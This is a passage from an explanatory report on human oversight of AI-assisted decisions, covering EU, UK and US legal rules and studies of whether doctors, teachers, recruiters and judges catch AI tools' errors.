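The duty reaches further than the data protection tests, but claimants may find it hard to enforce. In a later case, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it can be, because a rational decision may require information about the AI's reliability. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case, not about AI,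 that suggests a more demanding duty for some immigration detention decisions.

The argument also matters for asylum. The Home Office uses one AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search for policy information. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) considers both tools under public law and data protection law. Neither tool recommends an outcome, but an official who relies on a summary that leaves out part of the applicant's account could still decide without essential information.

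### The EU AI Act, clause by clause

The EU AI Act regulates the decision, the AI system and the organisations that supply and use it. Its human oversight rules cover "high-risk" AI, which includes AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 is addressed mainly to the provider. Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out,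 or do both.

Paragraph 4 comes closest to a description of the reviewer. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
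- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Paragraph 4 requires only that the reviewer be able to do these things. If a hospital's thyroid tool had clear explanations of its flags, a warning about automation bias and a prominent override button, its provider could comply even if no doctor ever pressed the button. The warning also may not prevent automation bias.

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. But EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, even though a false match can lead to an arrest in some of these settings.

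Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use and inform the provider if a serious risk appears, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must tell workers before using high-risk AI in the workplace. A deployer that uses a listed system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. Neither article sets a minimum review time for each case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

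None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026, an amending regulation moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed, stand-alone uses, and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), listed systems already on the market by the 2027 date will face the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified. A private company could therefore keep using an older, unmodified tool without these duties.

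### California's rules for insurers and other businesses

US states have set more specific rules for health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide what is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

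SB 1120 specifies the reviewer's qualifications and what they must consider. It also forbids insurers from using a tool that bases its determination solely on group data. This partly answers Susienka's worry about judging individuals by statistics, since the insurer can use evidence from earlier patients but must also consider the individual patient.

Other states have since passed similar laws, including Arizona and Texas in 2025. Arizona's House Bill 2175 requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas's Senate Bill 815 goes further by barring the firms and staff who review treatment requests from using an automated system to make even part of an adverse determination.

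California's privacy regulations cover a wider range of decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology falls outside that description only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer does not meet all three conditions, the business must give notice before using the technology and explain its use on request. In many cases it must also offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human. Rijo reports that these duties apply from 1 January 2027.

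An earlier draft of the regulator's rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by supplying a score that the decision-maker treats as a key factor. The regulator dropped this category from the final rules, so a reviewer who meets the three conditions can rely heavily on a score without triggering these duties.

### A recruiter with three seconds per applicant

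Suppose an employer's software ranks the applicants for a job, and a recruiter rejects the bottom 200 in ten minutes, spending three seconds on each. The recruiter has completed the supplier's training and has full authority to keep any applicant under consideration, but looks only at the ranking.

| Rule | Does the review count? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Almost certainly not, because the recruiter has considered none of the other relevant data | The rejections are unlawful unless an exception applies |
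| UK Articles 22A to 22D | No, on the ICO's draft reading | The employer may reject the applicants this way but must provide the safeguards |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The Act has no such test for individual decisions | The employer must show that the recruiter had enough competence, training, authority and support |
| California's privacy regulations, from January 2027 | No, because the recruiter has not analysed other relevant information | The employer's duties on automated decisions apply |

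The Tameside duty would not help these applicants if the employer is a private company, because it binds public authorities.

The review fails under the first, second and fourth rules, even though the recruiter has authority and training, because the recruiter ignored everything except the ranking. None of these rules sets a minimum review time, but a duty to consider the relevant information implies one. Spending three minutes on each of the 200 applications would take ten hours, and an employer that bought the software to save that time has little reason to allow it.

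Under the EU rule, the employer might argue that automated rejection was necessary for entering into a contract. The 2017 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may have no practical alternative to an automated first sift. An employer with 200 rejections to consider would have a weaker case. The supplier may also have obligations, because the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that its ranking is itself a decision under Article 22 if the recruiter draws strongly on it.

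Three seconds could be enough for a hospital to check that an applicant for a nursing post has no nursing registration and reject them. The ICO does not count it as an automated decision when a system applies a simple rule that a person has already set. A ranking is different because it depends on an evaluation of each applicant, which the recruiter cannot check by looking at a position on a list.

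Proving what happened might be difficult. Logs could show 200 rejections in ten minutes, but the recruiter might have read the applications the day before. The ICO therefore expects organisations to record how the human was involved. Many employers may not realise they need to. Keystone Law (2026) reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions.

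### Do oversight rules make bad tools look safe?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks laws like these can do harm even when organisations obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they depended on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively. The research Green reviewed suggested that people mostly could not, since reviewers often missed mistakes and their overrides did not reliably improve decisions.

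Green's second criticism is that if review does not work but everyone assumes it does, a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool it should have rejected. The vendor can say that the tool only gives advice, and the agency can point to the official who made the decision. Courts can reason similarly. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a secret commercial formula's score for the risk of reoffending, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion helped to justify using a score that the defendant could not fully examine.

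Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it. A benefits agency could, for example, give its caseworkers a set of past claims, some with wrong scores, and measure how often they caught the wrong scores and how often they overrode correct ones, before the tool affected any claimant.

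The AI Act takes a small step in this direction. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems, and to describe their oversight measures. But they do not have to show that these measures work. Huq's version of the Tameside duty could require an authority to investigate a tool's reliability, though a court would usually consider this only after someone had challenged a decision.

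Defenders of oversight rules can point to what happens without human review. In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch regulator, argued that the drivers' cases "should first have been reviewed by a human". The rule allowed the regulator to act for drivers who had lost income without warning. This is a good reason to keep a right to human review, but it does not answer Green's criticism, which concerns reviews that do take place.

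A better reply is that poor results from hurried or untrained reviewers do not show that review must fail. Sterz, Baum and colleagues, for instance, treat effective oversight as something organisations can achieve under the right conditions. The AI Act also sets requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management alongside oversight, so it does not rely on the reviewer to make a bad tool safe. Green could accept this and still ask the agency to show that its own reviewers meet the conditions for effective oversight.

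Green's proposal also has a drawback. Agencies rarely prove that their unaided decisions are accurate, and a strict demand for proof could keep a poor human process in place while a better one waits for approval. Proof would also be slow where it takes years to learn whether a decision was right. The proposal is most practical where an agency has many past cases with known outcomes, because it can then compare its caseworkers' results with and without the tool within weeks.

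## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Medicine has come closest to the kind of test Green wants agencies to run. Researchers can take scans or case histories with known answers, plant errors in the AI's output, and count how many the doctors correct. In most of these experiments, doctors followed many of the wrong outputs even when they had the evidence to reject them. Hospital records look more reassuring. In one large health system, radiologists who disagreed with an AI tool were usually right.

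These studies' results differ partly because they make different comparisons. Some compare doctors' accuracy when the AI was right with their accuracy when it was wrong, which measures how much their accuracy depends on the AI's. Only a comparison with the same doctors' accuracy without AI can show whether the tool made them worse. Hospital records often lack that baseline and may cover only the cases where doctor and tool disagreed.

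### Mammograms with planted errors

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports these results:

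| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate. Even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. But the experiment didn't test radiologists without the tool. They might also have misjudged some of those 12 images on their own, and the correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column, so the drop from 80 to 20 per cent may exaggerate how much the tool reduced the inexperienced group's accuracy. Sánchez adds that real tools make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

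Wrong advice from people may mislead doctors about as much as wrong advice from AI. Sánchez describes another experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

In a smaller study that did measure unaided performance, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the typical reader found 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The extra misses with the prompts were omission errors. The researchers deliberately filled the test with cases the AI got wrong, so the drop may differ in size in ordinary screening.

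### A heart-sound classifier that stopped working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice when an AI tool malfunctioned. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors still working under supervision, and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 heart-sound recordings, also shown on screen as a moving trace, and classified them as normal or abnormal. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in earlier testing as 96 per cent.

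In fact, the researchers had set the AI's recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture on screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could change it after seeing the recommendation. This procedure, called cognitive forcing, makes reviewers think for themselves. The second group's first answers also gave the researchers a baseline for how that group performed without the AI.

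Participants' average accuracy with the AI's recommendations fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58 per cent of the errors there. From the second block on, they did better than the AI, so they were correcting some of its errors. But they did worse than the unaided baseline, which did not decline significantly. Afterwards, only 12.5 per cent of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5 per cent said it had.

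It may seem odd that doctors could outperform a tool and still do worse than they would have done alone. Suppose a doctor forms a view, sees the AI's answer, and gives way in a fixed share $s$ of disagreements. Giving way fixes a mistake if the AI was right and spoils a good answer if the AI was wrong. If the doctor's unaided accuracy is $b$ and the AI's is $r$, the cases that only the AI got right outnumber the cases that only the doctor got right by $r - b$, because the cases that both got right cancel out. The final accuracy is therefore

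$$b + s(r - b),$$

which always lies between the doctor's accuracy and the AI's. Take a doctor who is right 75 per cent of the time alone and gives way in one disagreement out of three (both figures are invented). With an AI that is 90 per cent accurate, the doctor reaches 80 per cent. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60 per cent, the doctor's falls to 70, and with an AI that is always wrong it falls to 50. The doctor can escape this only by giving way less often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. That is difficult for someone who has not noticed that the AI is failing.

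Cognitive forcing brought no overall improvement, even though participants who had already answered needed only to stick to their answers. In the last block, the participants who answered first scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They tentatively suggest that participants came to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that answered first, confidence in the initial answers had dropped significantly by the third block, although those answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth block. A doctor who keeps disagreeing with a supposedly 96 per cent accurate system, and has no correct answers to check against, may reasonably doubt their own hearing.

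With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in each block, the reversed result for cognitive forcing could easily be due to chance. Everyone also saw the blocks in the same order, so later answers could reflect tiredness, although a steady unaided baseline makes that less likely. In the last block the AI was wrong every time, which is hard to imagine outside a laboratory. Half of the recordings were normal, so even random guesses would have been right about half the time. The middle blocks are more realistic, and participants did worse with the AI than without it in those too.

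### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Doctors can choose whether to ask a chatbot for a diagnosis, and it gives reasons for its answer. Qazi and colleagues studied this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional references. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

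Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with clean advice averaged 84.9 per cent and doctors with flawed advice 73.3 per cent, a gap of 11.6 points. The trial's main result is an adjusted gap of 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), which is a statistical model's estimate of the gap if the two groups had been alike in the other respects the model takes into account. With only 22 doctors in each group, chance differences between the groups can hide part of an effect, and here the adjustment widened the gap.

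Both averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because they cover all six cases and only three had errors. If the doctors with flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, they must have averaged about 62 per cent on the other three. Their first choice of diagnosis was correct in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent in the other group, and the same calculation with those figures also gives about 62 per cent.

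The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it cannot say whether these doctors would have done better with no chatbot at all. Sánchez points out that it cannot measure the value of the AI course either, since every participant had taken it. It does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect them. (Qazi and colleagues later tested a behavioural "nudge" as a remedy, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

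### Learning from patients who recover

Doctors in these experiments had little chance to find out that the AI was wrong. In practice, they see what happens to their patients, which might help them notice a bad tool. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 people who reported working as doctors.

Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The participant decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label.

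Participants gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, and their average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others. Their average rating for the patients with the discouraging label was therefore about right, but they had still withheld a useful drug from nearly half of those patients.

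In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. Participants rated its effectiveness at about 68 for the group labelled highly sensitive and 47 for the other, when the correct answer was zero for both. A doctor who gives a drug to most patients and sees most of them recover has few untreated patients for comparison. People make this mistake without AI too, and the experiment had no unlabelled group, so the labels can explain why the ratings differed but may not explain why participants thought the drug worked.

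These results measure learning, not how often clinicians catch mistakes. Vinas and colleagues concede that following the label may have been sensible at first, since the participants knew nothing about the disease and most doctors learn to work within established classifications. That justification is weaker after 60 patients. A real doctor would also know each patient's history and might see the same disease for years, but real patients seldom recover or fail to recover at once, so feedback in a clinic is usually slower and harder to interpret.

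### What hospital records add

The strongest evidence that doctors catch AI's mistakes comes from Northwell Health, a US health system. In a study published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, its researchers examined 32,501 CT scans that radiologists had read over 18 months with the help of Aidoc's software. The software flags suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs that can kill quickly. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the radiologists and the software agreed on 97.8 per cent of the scans. Specialist chest radiologists reviewed all the disagreements and found that the original radiologist had been right in 88.7 per cent of them.

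RT, a magazine for respiratory therapists, gives the number of clots that the software missed and the radiologists found as 483. Together with the published percentages, that allows an approximate count of all the disagreements:

| Type of disagreement | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reported a clot that the AI had not flagged | 483 | about 55 |
| Radiologist rejected a clot that the AI had flagged | about 145 | about 25 |

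The radiologists therefore corrected roughly 630 wrong outputs and overturned about 80 correct ones, so their review removed many more errors than it added. The 483 clots are especially good evidence because the software had raised no alert on those scans, and a radiologist who relied on the lack of an alert would have missed them.

But the study cannot show how often radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. The specialists reviewed only disagreements, so if the radiologist and the software both missed a clot, the scan counted as a correct negative. A radiologist who followed a wrong output would have produced this kind of agreement. The study's finding that radiologists detected 99.2 per cent of clots with the AI's help has the same weakness. The study also has no figure for radiologists working without the AI. The specialists' verdicts may also be less reliable than they look. An earlier conference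 report, AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, said the radiologists were right in only 77 per cent of disagreements (545 of 708 scans). The rate of disagreement matches the published study's, so either the reviewers changed their minds about some 80 scans or the researchers counted them differently.

How often doctors are right when they disagree with an AI tool also depends on how good the tool is. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI's output differed in some way from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 examinations, and a specialist sided with the report in all but two of these. This reflects the quality of the software more than that of the radiologists. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* covers a fracture-detection tool that was about 94 per cent accurate and that radiologists could use as they saw fit. The radiologists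 and the AI disagreed in 144 cases, and the totals imply that the radiologists were right in only 68 of them. They missed 57 fractures that the AI had found, so some doctors do dismiss or ignore good advice.

*External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* did check every scan for lung clots against a reference standard. On scans from three centres, the AI alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and radiologists with the AI made 7. Even if all 7 remaining errors came from the AI, the radiologists corrected 36 of its 43, or 84 per cent. That is better than in any of the planted-error experiments, and the AI made these errors itself. However, most of the AI's errors (36 of 43) were false alarms, which a radiologist can check by looking at the marked spot, whereas the AI marks nothing when it misses a clot.

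Catching errors may also get harder as doctors become used to a tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed another US hospital system as it introduced an AI tool for detecting lung clots and used it for up to five years. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the AI's positive flags in the first year, but only 12 per cent by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually correct, or they may have stopped checking them so carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that fear of being sued for a missed clot could have the same effect. Their data show whether radiologists agreed with the AI but not who was right, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

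By the fifth year the typical radiologist rejected none of the AI's flags, while some still rejected about half. Unless their patients were very different, they cannot all have been trusting the tool the right amount. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the tool arrived, which is mildly reassuring, but most patients do not have a clot, so a few extra missed clots would hardly change the death rate. The radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so many of them could have started to form their own view, which may have protected them from deferring too much to the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues contrast their records with an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

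### Loss of skill

Doctors can catch an AI's mistakes only if they can do some of the work without it. If regular use of AI erodes that ability, they will probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes, even if they stay alert.

The main evidence comes from a 2025 study of four colonoscopy centres in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a drop of about a fifth.

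Nobody had assigned doctors or periods at random, so the patients may have been different in the later months. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection in unaided examinations (quoted by HMP Global Learning Network).

A separate Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

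| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI but showed no significant benefit afterwards, so they did not seem to have learned much from it. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps in the last phase than in the first, and five found more.

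The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during a period when they were using AI for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would not help a hospital that plans to keep its AI, because its doctors would remain in the same situation as the Polish doctors. The Norwegian study is also too small to rule out a modest loss. Three of its less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and the counts rely on doctors' own estimates of polyp size.

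A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years after the software arrived and found that their detection without it did not decline. Doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve with three years of practice, which could hide a loss caused by the AI. So the fear of lasting deskilling rests mainly on one short study, which a better-controlled study has not confirmed. None of these studies measured the catch rate.

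### Planted errors and real ones

Laboratory experiments leave out much of what helps doctors catch mistakes. Schlicker's participants heard a heartbeat but could not examine the patient, and the mammogram readers could not ask a colleague. In a hospital, a later test may expose an error that the first doctor missed. Volunteers may also take less care than a doctor who will have to face the patient. Some experiments used an AI that made more mistakes than any hospital would accept for long, such as one that was wrong about three mammograms in ten.

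There are equally good reasons to think that doctors do worse in practice than in experiments. People in an experiment know that someone is watching, and they usually have only one task. Schlicker and colleagues expect tiredness, competing demands and time pressure to make oversight harder on a ward, where a malfunction may also be subtler or come and go. They add that years of using a highly accurate system may increase trust in it. The doctors in Qazi's study had 75 minutes for six cases and still followed some of the bad advice.

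The high rate of planted errors could raise or lower the catch rate. A doctor who sees several obvious mistakes in an hour may become suspicious and check everything, while one who has seen none for a month may stop looking. But the high error rate certainly inflates the total harm. In the mammogram experiment, the AI was wrong in 30 per cent of the later images and inexperienced radiologists failed to correct about 80 per cent of those errors, so about 24 in every 100 images were rated wrongly after a wrong suggestion. With the same catch rate and a tool that is wrong once in 100 images, the figure would be 0.8. If radiologists grew complacent because errors were rare and caught only one in ten, it would rise only to 0.9. A hospital with an accurate tool could therefore have very inattentive reviewers and few bad outcomes until the tool began to fail.

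## Do employers, lenders, teachers, judges and insurers correct the AI's mistakes?

A biopsy or another scan can often show later whether a doctor was right to overrule an AI tool. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned for trial. Researchers who study these decisions therefore have to choose what counts as a mistake, and their choice affects what they find. In some of their studies, people deferred to the AI too easily, while in others they often overrode it and made worse decisions as a result.

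### Teachers and a mark that is plainly wrong

Researchers studying marking can set the right answer in advance, as Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one pupil's answers to a five-part exercise, a list showing which parts were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was always wrong. It was too harsh for teachers shown a pupil with four right answers, who deserved 8, and too lenient for those shown a pupil with one right answer, who deserved 2.

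The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the mark came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave their own mark. The "fairness gap" is the difference between this mark and the one the pupil deserved, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3.

| Proposed mark | Mark deserved | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label |
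|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers who saw a harsh mark corrected roughly half of the error, but less when they thought an AI had given the mark. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (22 per cent) after adjusting for the teachers' subjects, regions and other characteristics, and by 0.20 points (about 14 per cent) without adjustment. Both differences are small for a single exercise, but either could matter to a pupil near a pass mark.

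The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient marks, but the estimate is imprecise, and the effect could be as large as the one for harsh marks. Teachers also left lenient marks further from the correct mark than harsh ones, whoever had supposedly given them. Some may have been reluctant to give a pupil 2 out of 10.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took the AI's harshness as a sign of competence, but their evidence is weak. They asked teachers about the grader's ability only after the marking, and on average teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, whether the grading was harsh or lenient. The effect of the label appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree or were confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. If those differences are real, a school could not rely on its most technically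 confident staff to be its best reviewers.

The list gave these teachers the right answer, so the problem was more that they declined to correct an error fully than that they missed it. A teacher marking a real essay has no such list. Goulas and colleagues think that ambiguity and tiredness could make teachers rely more on the AI, or on their own judgment instead.

### Fair and discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

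*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In the experiment, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They imitated work by adding up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They imitated borrowing by receiving money that tripled in value and deciding how much to pay back.

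The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from a fair model, a generic model or no AI. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

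A professional in this experiment could err by choosing the applicant who performed worse or by letting gender or nationality influence the choice, and avoiding one mistake could mean making the other. The generic models were about 91 per cent accurate and the fair ones about 85 per cent, although the researchers did not test either kind on a separate set of applicants. Most participants would have earned more by following either kind of model than they did by choosing for themselves, so the most profitable policy for those with a generic model was to discriminate.

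The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. But they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Joint Research Centre, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

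Even weak influence changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, their preference for women disappeared. With the discriminatory AI, they preferred men, and Italian applicants also did worse.

The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, about as much with AI as without it. Before choosing, they had stated which types of applicant they favoured, and both Germans and Italians tended to favour people of their own nationality. A professional who wanted a German applicant could override the fair AI to get one, and the fair AI did not remove the bias by nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the overall pattern as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to follow algorithmic advice, rather than automation bias.

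Participants in the experiment had little chance to show what they could add, because they saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI used. Those who had AI advice earned no more than those without it. In interviews afterwards, participants said they were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular situation. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, similarly argues from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. That may be true of a loan officer who can phone the applicant and ask about a gap in their income, which the participants could not do.

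### What recruiters do with low scores

Recruiters at work may defer to AI more than these volunteers did, at least when they reject people. In *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO reports that most employers it talked to believed their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. But the regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

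A case study in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same ICO report, describes a manager using a tool that rates job candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

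The ICO's findings cover whether anyone considered the candidates, so they don't show how many of the rejected candidates were suitable. The employers had also volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them. Still, under the arrangement it describes, an interviewer would probably notice if the software wrongly gave someone a green score, but the employer would never find out about a wrong red score because that candidate would not be interviewed.

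More overriding would not necessarily produce better hires. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied companies that gave hiring managers the results of a job test. Managers who often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires, judged by how long the new workers stayed. Managers could therefore make mistakes by overruling low scores, as well as by accepting them without review like the managers the ICO describes.

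### Bail judges who override the score

More field evidence comes from courts than from any other setting in this section. In bail cases, a judge decides whether someone who has been arrested should wait for trial at home or in jail. Release turns out badly if the person misses a court date or gets arrested again. Detention is a mistake if the person would have done neither, but nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done at home. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the same decision system researchers hope to improve.

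Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges receive a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode about 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain.

A judge who overrides the algorithm may only be more lenient than its designers, which is a difference in values and not an error. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or get arrested again. If the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have included only 12 such people, the judge chose the wrong people to release. (These figures are invented.)

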